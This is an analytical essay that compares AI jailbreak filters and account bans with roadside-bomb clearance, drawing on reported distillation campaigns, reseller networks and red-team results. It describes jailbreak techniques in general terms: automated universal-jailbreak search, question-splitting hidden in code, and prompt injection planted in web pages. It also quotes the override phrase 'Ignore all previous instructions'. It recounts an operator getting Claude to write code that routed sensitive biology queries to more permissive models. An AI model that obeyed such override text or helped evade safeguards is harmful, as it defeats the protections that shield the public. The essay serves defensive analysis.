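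Attackers do not need to adapt if developers do not patch their safeguards. *Security Stress Test* (2026) describes FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose safeguards were built into the model itself. A public jailbreak written for its predecessor worked unchanged, and low-skill attacks succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time. When anyone can download a model, its developer cannot patch the copies that other people already run.

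Patches often block only part of the attack they respond to. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public jailbreaks they collected because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording. The underlying techniques still worked on Grok and Gemini. Bomb makers similarly kept the radio trigger and switched to another signal, but rewriting a prompt takes minutes and needs no new parts.

How much patching helps depends on both the developer's speed and the cost of finding the next jailbreak. Suppose an attacker works for *T* days to find a jailbreak, uses it for *D* days until the developer blocks it, and then starts again:

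share of time with a working jailbreak = *D* / (*T* + *D*)

The table uses eight-hour working days. Its numbers are illustrative, but one day is close to UK AISI's seven hours, and 12.5 days equals the 100 hours it took to find a universal jailbreak for the exchange filter.

| Days to find a jailbreak (illustration) | Days until the patch | Share of time with a working jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 94% |
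| 12.5 | 15 | 55% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 12.5 | 1 | 7% |

A stronger filter or a faster patch helps only moderately by itself, but together they keep the attacker out most of the time. However, the formula favours the defender by assuming that the developer notices each jailbreak as soon as somebody uses it. A careful attacker may stay unnoticed for months or save up several jailbreaks in advance. On the other hand, the formula also ignores that each patch may make the next jailbreak harder to find.

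A single patch is less likely to work against an automated attacker. After UK AISI shared its results, Anthropic and OpenAI both developed specific countermeasures. But the institute warned that improving the filters might not be enough, because its program is a general method for finding jailbreaks and can search for new ones after each patch.

### Falling robustness or a flattering first test?

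If nobody changes a filter or the model behind it, the filter remains vulnerable to the same attacks throughout its use. Its score on a fixed list of test prompts also stays the same, apart from random variation in the model's answers. But finding a bypass gets easier as people share methods and build better tools. The filter can also block a smaller share of real attacks over time, because attackers stop using the ones that fail. Similarly, metal detectors could never find bombs without metal, but this limitation mattered little until somebody built such bombs.

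Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had originally passed tests that were too easy. The defences had not changed since their designers reported attack success rates near zero, and the new attacks relied mainly on existing ideas that the designers could have tried themselves. These defences were therefore never as robust as the original results suggested.

The public took 3,700 hours to find one universal jailbreak for Anthropic's first filters in 2025, and a year later an automated attacker could find one for a few hundred dollars. The cost had probably fallen for anyone who had such a program. Between those two results, four people each found a universal jailbreak for the rebuilt version, after an average of 27 hours. This is not evidence of a further fall, because the average excludes everyone who failed, and the questions and scoring may also have differed.

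Repeated tests of successive versions give mixed results. In the experts' attacks, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, they found about as many in the newer version or more. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked. The institute succeeded in every round with GPT-5.6, so fixing known jailbreaks still left others to find. Published accounts do not show whether each round took longer than the last, which would be the best sign that the fixes were increasing the effort attackers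 needed.

Nobody appears to have published a test in which equally skilled attackers with the same budget return to an unchanged filter every few months. Such a test would show whether a filter's robustness had fallen or had been overestimated at first. Trebbi and colleagues could look for a trend in the Afghan records because these used broadly the same categories for nearly nine years. Tests of filters have mostly changed the attackers, the questions and the system at once. A developer could run this test fairly easily by keeping an old filter available to its testers after replacing it for everyone else.

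## What would "attack the network" mean for an AI provider?

When a developer patches a jailbreak, the person who found it can look for another, much as a bomb maker could keep making bombs after a patrol dug one up. The Pentagon responded by targeting bomb makers and their suppliers, with disputed results. An AI provider cannot arrest anyone, but most of its attackers have to use its service, so it can close their accounts, sue them and warn other companies about them.

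### Who does what

| Bomb network | Nearest counterpart | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb maker | Someone who devises jailbreaks | Payments for reporting them, lawsuits |
| Trainer who spreads designs | Someone who shares or sells jailbreaks | Watching forums, seizing websites |
| Supplier | Reseller of stolen or disguised access | Linking and banning accounts, identity checks |
| Emplacer | User who seeks harmful output | Bans, reports to the police |
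| Explosives and parts | Laboratory supplies and anything else needed to act on the output | Screening by the companies that sell them |

Some kinds of harm need only part of this network. A fake sexual image does harm without any supplies, whereas someone who wants a biological weapon still needs a laboratory after the model has answered. A person who devises a jailbreak and uses it alone is also hard to trace, because they have no partners or customers who could lead investigators to them.

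Resellers matter most to attackers with little skill. ARI's policy paper *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* calculates that five layers of defence that each stop 90 per cent of attacks would together let through only 0.001 per cent, if they fail independently. But someone who buys a working jailbreak along with another person's account gets past several layers with one purchase. ARI also points out that such layers make an attack harder and more expensive without adding to the risk of punishment, a weakness that route clearance shared.

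### Microsoft and the sellers of stolen access

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia over the activities of a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, members collected customers' login details from public sources and used them to get into AI services. They altered what the services would do and resold the access, with instructions for making harmful content such as sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft divides the group into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users.

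The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. By late February 2025 the company had named four people, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and was preparing to refer members of the group to the police. It withheld the names of two more, in Florida and Illinois, to protect possible criminal investigations (Claims Journal, 2025). Microsoft calls the four the primary developers of the tools, but its chart of the group lists three of them as providers, so the lawsuit seems to have exposed more sellers than toolmakers.

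The group's members were clearly alarmed. They speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other, and others posted the lawyers' personal details online. One informer described a service with more than 3,500 users. Microsoft takes the members' reaction as proof of disruption and a "powerful deterrent impact", but it does not report how many harmful images the group's customers made before and after the seizure, or whether those customers found another seller. The case shows that a lawsuit can put real names to aliases and frighten people, which a ban cannot easily do, but it does not show that harm fell. Microsoft says that such operations are often continuous because adversaries adapt, and that they force criminals to rebuild at greater risk and expense.

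Storm-2139 had a free supply of exposed logins, much as Iraqi insurgents had unguarded munitions to loot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Affiliates also stole keys to AI services from companies they broke into, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If customers guarded their keys better, resellers would find them harder to get, even without a filter.

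### What investigators can see and a filter cannot

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists six steps in its investigators' work: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. These closely resemble the military targeting cycle. The main difference is that soldiers captured or killed a suspect, whereas Anthropic bans an account and the person behind it remains free to open another.

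Investigators have an advantage over a filter because they can look at many conversations together. In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese studio using Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these personas chatted with at least 25,000 real people, who believed they were talking to humans. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. No single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money from it, so a filter that reads one exchange at a time would have had little reason to block any of them.

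Anthropic banned the accounts and gave Apple and Google details of how the apps got through their reviews. The bans stopped this use of Claude, but the studio already used other companies' models for smaller jobs and may have been able to replace Claude with one of them.

### What happened after the bans

The best numbers on banned users come from cases of *distillation*, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but in these cases Anthropic says that Chinese companies secretly did it with Claude, which it does not offer in China. Copying a model differs from asking it for a forbidden answer, although some copiers also used jailbreak-like tricks to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. Copiers and jailbreakers can also buy access from the same kind of reseller.

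Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three companies. Anthropic linked the accounts through shared payment methods, internet addresses and coordinated timing. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

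The table compares the exchanges that Anthropic had counted by February with those it reported in September.

| Company | Reported in February | Reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days |
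| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days |

The September figures add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February total. The two totals cover different periods, and Anthropic may have become better at spotting this traffic, but DeepSeek and Moonshot evidently did not stop when Anthropic publicly named them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Up to the summer, bans increased in these cases, with no sign that copying decreased.

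Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), make similar accusations in a joint advisory on distillation. They name six companies, including all those in the table except Xiaomi. The agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' own data.

A ban can still hurt if it comes quickly. It adds to the attacker's costs as follows:

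added cost per exchange = cost of a new account / exchanges made before the ban

Alibaba's use peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day through about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Suppose, for illustration, that a new fraudulent account costs $10. If Anthropic bans it after 30 days, the account costs about 0.04 cents per exchange. If Anthropic bans it after two hours, the account makes only about 70 exchanges, at about 14 cents each.

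Banning quickly matters less against someone who wants a single set of instructions, because a ban two hours after a successful jailbreak is too late. But finding the jailbreak may take many attempts, and bans make those expensive. UK AISI's $330 automated attack took hundreds of thousands of attempts, from accounts that were exempt from bans. At 70 attempts per account and $10 an account, 200,000 attempts would cost about $28,000 in accounts alone. Real attackers also work by trial and error. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting its reasoning, and then scaled up the few that worked. A filter that forces attackers to make many attempts and a system that quickly bans them for trying therefore make each other more effective.

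### A measured fall, and where the copiers went

In October, Anthropic went beyond counting bans. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that early evidence suggests new methods cut the data harvested by copiers by around 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as referring to the number of reasoning tokens extracted, so the figure does not cover ordinary answers.

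*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. Anthropic also stopped newly created accounts from editing the text that comes before Claude's reasoning, a common way of getting the model to reveal that reasoning, and added a two-stage filter against extraction. Accounts that keep trying now face tighter limits, and users have to pay for requests that the filter blocks. Because Anthropic introduced these measures within a few months of each other, the total fall does not show how much the bans contributed. Much of it may have come from hardening the service, which is closer to defeating the device than to attacking the network.

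Copiers can still learn a lot from what they are allowed to see. In Anthropic's tests, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on a standard programming test, and one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8 per cent. The figure can only include extraction that Anthropic knows about.

Less copying of Claude might mean more copying of other models. Anthropic observed Zhipu trying to copy Fable 5's computer-hacking skills and giving up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. Bomb makers likewise switched methods when jammers blocked their radios. The safeguards protected Fable 5 and may have left Zhipu with worse material, but they did not stop the copying.

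OpenAI has dealt with similar attempts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity the company saw in one campaign to the first week of July 2026. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing its protected reasoning, without breaking into any database.

### Warnings between companies

Because banned attackers can switch to another service, warning other companies may do more good than the ban itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation, prompted by a lead from WhatsApp, into a Cambodian network involved in romance, gambling and investment fraud. OpenAI passed further signals to other companies and the authorities. It also banned the accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT to lure in victims*. The scammers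 used ChatGPT to support the fraud, so those who lost access could probably continue with another model or write their own messages.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Like the count of 691 people whom JIEDDO's centre helped to kill or capture, this total mainly measures investigators' activity. It would rise if OpenAI got better at finding misuse or if misuse increased. The same report describes a probable Russian influence operation that had returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) again warned that attackers may use different models at different stages.

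Sometimes the model was not essential to the campaign. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that set up a fake research centre and hired local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk notes that these employees, not the AI, seem to have produced much of the centre's published material. OpenAI closed the accounts, but that would not have stopped the employees from writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that another campaign reached fairly small audiences, so the ban cannot have prevented much harm unless the campaign was about to grow.

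Sharing information is also the main way to counter resellers who spread their traffic over several companies. The three US agencies warn that some copiers switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. Each provider then sees only part of the campaign, so the agencies recommend comparing activity across AI developers, cloud platforms and services that resell access to many models. There is good reason to expect this to work better than acting alone, but none of these cases measures how much better.

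### Identity checks for sensitive work

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military institute, aimed to change how well the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, disguising their traffic as American.

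Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays. The operator was back within days, and within weeks had bought new subscriptions under new identities and changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for that change, because the operator presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

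The filters worked better in a second case. A researcher outside the US spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest, which provided mainly clerical help by the company's own estimate. If Anthropic is right, the filters reduced the harm before anyone closed an account.

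Anthropic now requires some users to prove their identity, for example when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans those who fail to do so. For the most advanced biology, it argues that the only safe approach is a trusted-user programme, which limits access to people and institutions the company has checked. Such programmes could also help the legitimate biologists whom Fable 5's filter kept blocking.

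Identity checks should make it harder to return under a new name, although resellers already use false identities and stolen cards, and could pay real people to pass a check for them. A more basic problem is that a person's identity does not reveal their intent. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, and the company does not claim they meant harm. Whoever decides which laboratories to admit still has to judge research that could lead to a vaccine or a weapon, but they have more information than a filter does and far fewer people to assess. There seem to be no public figures on how much misuse the checks prevent.

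### Paying for jailbreaks

Companies can also offer a bounty for confidential reports of jailbreaks, to win over the people who devise the attacks, who correspond to the bomb makers. Anthropic's paid tests show that outsiders can find weaknesses for a developer to fix, but not that the reward attracted anyone who would otherwise have sold the jailbreak to criminals.

A bounty may be too small for that. If the service with 3,500 users had charged each of them an arbitrary $10 a month, its owner would have collected $35,000 a month, and a single payment would have to be very large to compete. A bounty is more likely to attract students, hobbyists and security professionals, who would not have used the jailbreak to do harm but might have posted it online for others to copy. Rewarding them is still useful, because publication gives the method to people who could never have found it themselves.

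Someone could also sell a jailbreak for months and then report it for the reward. In ordinary computer security, criminals already both exploit flaws and collect bounties. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted.

### Mistakes and privacy

Investigators can harm innocent users, just as filters can, and the harm may be worse because a ban takes away everything a person uses the account for. The US agencies advise companies to look out for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, but a keen new customer may do that too. If an account is using a stolen key, the key's rightful owner is already a victim and may also lose access. Professional safeguard testers send the same prompts as attackers. UK AISI was exempt from bans, but an independent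 researcher may not be.

Anthropic's extraction filter reportedly flags less than 0.1 per cent of requests wrongly, and the company charges for blocked requests only when a filter is at least that accurate. A wrongly blocked customer therefore pays without getting an answer. The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. An innocent customer would then get worse answers without knowing why, and Anthropic's plan to do this to some users of Fable 5 caused a backlash for that reason.

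Linking accounts also requires a company to keep records of what people do and sometimes to read their conversations. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. It also found that DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, so its investigators learned about internal documents, working passwords and surveillance footage from people who thought they were using a different company's model.

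Some business customers have an agreement that the provider will not store their conversations. This protects their trade secrets and their own customers' privacy, but the chikungunya platform also used such an agreement to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic concludes that it will need to retain some data to provide safe access to advanced biology. That is probably right if it wants to investigate misuse, but other biologists using the service would also lose some privacy.

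### Models with no account to close

These account measures don't work against someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that such models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by 6-7 months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

In that field, a person banned from the best closed model would therefore have to wait perhaps six or seven months to get similar help without an account. The wait could be longer or shorter for other dangerous skills. A few months' delay can be useful if others use the time, for example to fix software flaws that the stronger model has found, but it does little against a patient attacker if nobody acts in the meantime.

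This gives the campaign against copying a purpose beyond protecting the developers' business. The US agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. If copying helps downloadable models catch up, preventing it lengthens the delay. Anthropic also argues that copied models do not inherit the original's safeguards. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since copiers choose which abilities to train and have no particular reason to include refusals.

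### Checks on physical supplies

Screening purchases works regardless of which AI model the buyer used. A synthetic DNA company can compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. A novice with a jailbroken answer and no laboratory would have to get past this screening or find a seller that doesn't screen orders.

Screening would do much less to stop a well-equipped institute. Anthropic thinks the bird flu researcher's group probably had virus samples already, and a grant application that another customer wrote with Claude described access to high-containment laboratories. Screening is therefore most useful against novices, who are also the people Anthropic designed its biology filter to stop.

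Iraqi bomb makers avoided controls on explosives by using fertiliser, which anyone could buy. Synthetic DNA is more specialised, so controls on it should be harder to avoid. But a buyer could split an order between several companies so that no part looks dangerous, and the sellers would notice only if they compared their orders. Computer crime and fake images need no such supplies. For fraud, the nearest equivalents are app stores and payment services, so it made sense for Anthropic to alert Apple and Google to the dating apps.

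Biological attacks are too rare to show whether screening works. Testers can instead place suspicious orders, with the authorities' knowledge, and count how many the sellers fill.

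## Where does the minefield comparison fail?

A bomb and a parcel of synthetic DNA are physical objects, so anyone who intercepts one can keep it out of use. A harmful answer does not exist until somebody asks a model for it, so defenders cannot find it beforehand. If a filter blocks the request, the model can still produce the answer the next time someone asks.

### Nothing is used up

Suppose a road has 100 bombs and each sweep finds half of those that remain. Two sweeps leave 25, and if nobody plants any more, further sweeps will eventually clear the road. Now suppose 100 harmful requests arrive every day and a filter blocks 99 per cent of them. On average, one gets through each day. Blocking requests today doesn't change how many arrive tomorrow, unless it discourages someone or leads the provider to close an account.

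Insurgents replaced their bombs, so real roads rarely emptied like this. CENTCOM, the US military command responsible for Afghanistan, reports that one clearance unit there recovered or disabled more than 90 bombs in eight months. But every replacement took materials and work, and exposed the insurgents to some risk. Captain Sayer, whose company patrolled Route Alaska, told Stars and Stripes that insurgents had to work harder to replenish their arsenal. A jailbreaker whose request fails still has the text and can send it again.

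A successful jailbreak is also easier to repeat than a successful bombing. Anyone who gets a copy can use it until the provider blocks it. If all the attackers switch to it, a filter that stopped 99 per cent of attempts yesterday may stop almost none today. The Afghan find rate could not collapse that quickly, because each bomb exploded only once and insurgents had to build and plant another for the next attack.

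Part of this difference helps the defender. A bomb harms people who were not looking for it, and Sayer objected to avoiding dangerous roads because other people would then hit the bombs. Hardly anyone finds a jailbreak by accident, so an undiscovered one does little harm.

### What counts as a bomb?

A disposal technician can usually tell whether an object was a bomb by checking it for explosives, but there is no equivalent test for a harmful answer. In the 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked for a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise, but did not know how to write one.

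Carlini's own field had the clearer goal of making programs classify images correctly even after an attacker had altered them, yet it made very limited progress in ten years and over 9,000 papers. Carlini thought that text might be easier to defend because an attacker can change it in far fewer ways than an image, but that it would be harder to tell whether a defence worked. Carlini could test an image defence in two days but doubted that anyone knew how to do the same for a language model.

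Attackers can also split a forbidden question into parts that each look harmless. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that scatter the parts through ordinary-looking computer code and leave the model to reassemble them. A bomb maker can also transport harmless-looking parts, but has to assemble them before the bomb can work. In this kind of jailbreak, the model reassembles the question after the request has passed the input check. A filter that also checks the answer has a better chance of catching the attack.

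### Every request and every copy

The platoon that Vine describes in Iraq went out about five times a week. In the earlier example of a single road, one sweep a day missed more than a third of the bombs, even with a perfect detector. A provider can run its filter on every request, as if each convoy had its own sweep. This largely removes the timing problems of route clearance, and a perfect filter used this way would miss nothing.

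This gives the defender a large advantage. It also means evidence about how often to sweep a road has little bearing on filters, whose misses come almost entirely from checking an attack and failing to recognise it. But the filter also checks every harmless request, so even a tiny error rate can produce many false alarms.

Providers can also update a filter much faster than an army can replace its equipment. JIEDDO aimed to deliver new tools four to 24 months after identifying a need (Holzer, 2010, *How fast can counter-IED tools be fielded*). GAO reviewed 30 projects that the Pentagon had started for urgent military needs and found that 26 had met or expected to meet a two-year limit, although more than half had fallen behind schedule.

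By comparison, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrains a small filter against a new threat in 16 to 24 hours. This needs about two hours of human work, whereas the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. The Chinese security company Sangfor has used the system since April 2026, and in two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over.

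The process starts only after staff have confirmed a threat and collected at least 30 examples. The system can also search live traffic for harmful topics nobody has identified, by looking for conversations unlike its training data. It alerts staff once it finds at least 30 that resemble each other. By then, 30 harmful requests may already have got past the filter, so the time from the first miss to the update could be much longer than a day.

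Large providers can take longer. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting and retraining Fable 5's biology filter, partly because it consulted experts on the new rules. It responded faster to the jailbreak behind the US government's order of June 2026, with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure does not show how well the filter handles other techniques.

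A provider that can update quickly won't necessarily do so. Williams-King and colleagues report that for 22 months, until July 2024, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" made OpenAI's leading models disregard the standing instructions that developers had given them.

A provider can also shut a model down for everyone at once, as Anthropic did after the government's order. No army could close every road in a country so suddenly, and if it did, its own troops would run short of supplies.

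But if central control means that every customer's requests go through the same filter, a jailbreak that works for one attacker will probably work for all of them. In route clearance, a type of bomb that one patrol missed might be found by a second patrol, which could have a different crew or a dog, or be searching different soil.

### Rebuilding the road

A provider can retrain the model as well as the filter, which is a little like rebuilding the road to make bombs harder to hide. Williams-King and colleagues doubt that the usual retraining changes the model deeply enough. Developers do most safety training after the model has learned its other skills, and there are many more possible inputs than this training can cover.

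The paper compares the problem to memory errors, software bugs that can let an attacker overwrite parts of a running program. Decades of work on securing programs written in C and C++ had little success, whereas languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors by design. The paper presents proposals for AI models with safety built in from the start as research directions. Retraining is therefore a real advantage for the defender, though so far it is closer to repairing existing models than to building ones that are safe by design.

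### Failure and practice

A failed jailbreak usually wastes only a few seconds, whereas failure was dangerous for insurgents, at least when troops were hunting them. Testers of Anthropic's older pair of filters made about 53,000 attempts for each serious jailbreak they found, and no insurgency could have kept fighting if it lost 53,000 bombs for every success. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) also find in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that more attempts improve an attacker's chances.

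Bomb makers improved on designs that had partly worked, but they had to build each new version. Jailbreakers can automate some of this work: Anthropic reports that government testers from the US and Britain built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into a universal one.

Jailbreak attempts on a provider's service leave a record, which the provider can use to retrain the filter or close accounts. Attackers can avoid this by practising on a model downloaded to their own computers. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) notes that attacks often transfer from one model to another and are easy to modify.

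*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how well attacks transfer between models. It sorts attacks on five models into 625 types. All five models gave harmful answers to 28 of the types, while another 64 worked on only one model. An attacker who practises on the wrong model can therefore waste time.

Practising in private helps an attacker less against a filter than against a model's own refusals. Anyone can download a model, but a provider can keep its filter on its own servers. An attacker who has perfected a jailbreak at home still has to try it against the real filter, much as a bomb maker could test a trigger at home but might have no American jammer to test it against. Providers that use a publicly available filter lose this advantage.

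### What follows a miss

A bomb that a patrol misses can kill the next person to drive over it. A harmful answer usually causes no harm until someone acts on it, which gives other people a chance to intervene, although something like a fake sexual image can be harmful in itself.

The harm also depends on what else the attacker could have used. Anthropic has drafted a scale for grading jailbreaks that unlock hacking skills. It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can obtain it.

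One of the company's examples is a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a real and serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but it would score zero today because every security scanner can find it. Its severity changes even though the model's answer stays the same, whereas a bomb is just as deadly when there are others like it nearby.

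This way of grading jailbreaks suits Anthropic, which used a similar argument against the government's order. Anthropic said the reported jailbreak had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The principle is still sound, since an answer that anyone can get elsewhere adds little danger. However, a rare missed jailbreak could do far more damage than a roadside bomb if it helped someone make a biological weapon.

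Missed jailbreaks are also harder to notice than missed bombs. The Afghan find rate was calculated from records of both explosions and finds. A provider knows how many requests its filter blocked, but a successful jailbreak may look like an ordinary conversation. The provider can measure the filter's success rate on test attacks, but not on all the real attacks it faces.

### Is the road the space of possible inputs?

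A defender of the comparison could say that it should pair different things: the road may correspond to all the inputs that people could send, and the bombs to the inputs that produce harmful answers. Developers do search these inputs for weak spots, and a patch can remove some of them.

Munshi and colleagues provide evidence for this view. In their main experiment, a program wrote prompts and placed each on a 25-by-25 grid according to how indirect its request was and how much authority the user claimed. Two other models scored the tested model's answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (very harmful). For each square, the program kept the prompt that drew the most harmful answer and altered it to explore other squares, making 15,000 attempts per tested model.

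With Llama-3-8B, a small downloadable model, the program found prompts for 394 squares, and 370 of these scored above 0.5. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, 146 of 227 squares scored above 0.5. The harmful squares formed connected regions, so it makes sense to search around a known jailbreak, just as patrols looked for a second bomb near the first. With GPT-5 Mini, no square scored above 0.5. The model may still have weak spots, since the adaptive program that Nasr and colleagues used succeeded against it in most of their prompt-injection tests.

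Munshi and colleagues then protected Llama-3-8B with three defences in turn. The counts below are approximate because they come from percentages in the paper.

| Defence | Harmful squares | Of the original 370, still harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 370 |
| Filter for unusual text | 310 | 283 |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 283 | 259 |
| Rewriting the prompt by written rules | 107 | 101 |

All three defences left many harmful squares, including a few that had not been harmful before. Munshi and colleagues emphasise that the weak regions persist, but rewriting removed more than 70 per cent of the harmful squares from the map. Some of the removed squares may still be weak, because the program may have failed to find prompts for them again.

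They also offer a proof that certain defences can reshape these regions but not eliminate them. For a harmful prompt, it gives this lower limit:

lowest harm score after the defence = 0.5 − *L* × *K* × distance to the nearest safe prompt

*L* is how sharply the harm score can change between similar prompts, and *K* is how far apart the defence can move them. The paper estimates *L* at 6.75 and *K* at 13 or more, which makes their product at least 88. At a distance of 0.006, the formula's lower limit on the score is already below zero, where no score can fall. If distance is measured on the map, where each square is 0.04 wide, the formula therefore guarantees almost nothing, so the experiment's agreement with it is weak support for the proof.

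The proof also assumes that similar prompts remain similar after passing through the defence. A filter that allows one prompt and blocks a slightly different one breaks this assumption, so the result does not cover ordinary jailbreak filters. The result also does not cover filters that check the model's answer.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that harmful prompts can exist which a prompt filter cannot tell from ordinary ones if it uses far less computation than the model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) takes this to mean that such protections can always be beaten. But the theorem concerns a model built for the proof, so it does not show how easily anyone could find such a prompt for a particular commercial model.

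Treating inputs as the road therefore helps to explain why developers search near known jailbreaks, but two differences remain. A patrol can reach the end of a road, whereas the space of inputs is far too large to search completely. Attackers also do not plant the weak spots, which already exist when the developer releases the model. While the model and filter stay the same, attackers can only discover more of these weak spots, and every patch that works leaves fewer. This is closer to clearing an old minefield after a war than to clearing a road that insurgents keep mining, although a new model or a retrained filter may introduce new weak spots.

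### When the model can act

The delay between a harmful answer and any harm may disappear if the model is an *agent*, which can take actions such as running code or sending email. If someone jailbreaks an agent and has it delete a company's files, the damage may take only seconds, which makes a missed request much more like an explosion. Anthropic's draft scale partly reflects this by scoring a jailbreak higher when the model does more of the work of turning it into an attack.

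The resemblance is even closer for prompt injection. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page and wait for an agent to read them, much as an insurgent buries a bomb and waits for a vehicle. The instructions have a location, they can harm someone who never looked for them, and deleting them makes the page safe for the next agent. But the attacker can copy them to a thousand pages with far less effort than an insurgent needs to plant a thousand bombs.

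*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) recommends layered defences that allow for some attacks succeeding, much as Schneier, Brodt and colleagues do. Armour similarly protected the crews of clearance vehicles when bombs went off. A company can prevent or undo some damage by requiring a person to approve an agent's risky actions and by restoring deleted files from a backup, but neither measure can recover a secret that the agent has already sent to an attacker.

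The second argument is therefore convincing for agents with broad powers, and especially for prompt injection, but it does not change the comparison for a chatbot that only answers questions.

### Whom each difference favours

The importance of each row below depends on the attacker. Checking every request probably matters most against casual users, who give up after a few refusals. Against people who keep trying, it matters more that failed attempts have little consequence for them and that working jailbreaks can be reused.

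| Feature | Roads | Filters | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a block | Insurgents lose a bomb | The attacker can ask again | Attackers |
| Repeating a success | Needs another bomb | Needs only a copy of the text | Attackers |
| Identifying the target | Explosives usually settle it | People disagree about what is harmful | Attackers |
| Coverage | Occasional sweeps | Every request | Defenders |
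| Updates | Often months or years | Often hours to weeks, for all users at once | Defenders, though one bypass may work everywhere |
| Changing the ground | Hard to rebuild a road | The provider can retrain the model | Defenders |
| Failed attempts | Can cost a bomb or a life | Cost seconds but leave a record | Mostly attackers |
| Private practice | Usually without the army's equipment | On downloadable models, usually without the provider's filter | Attackers, less so against private filters |
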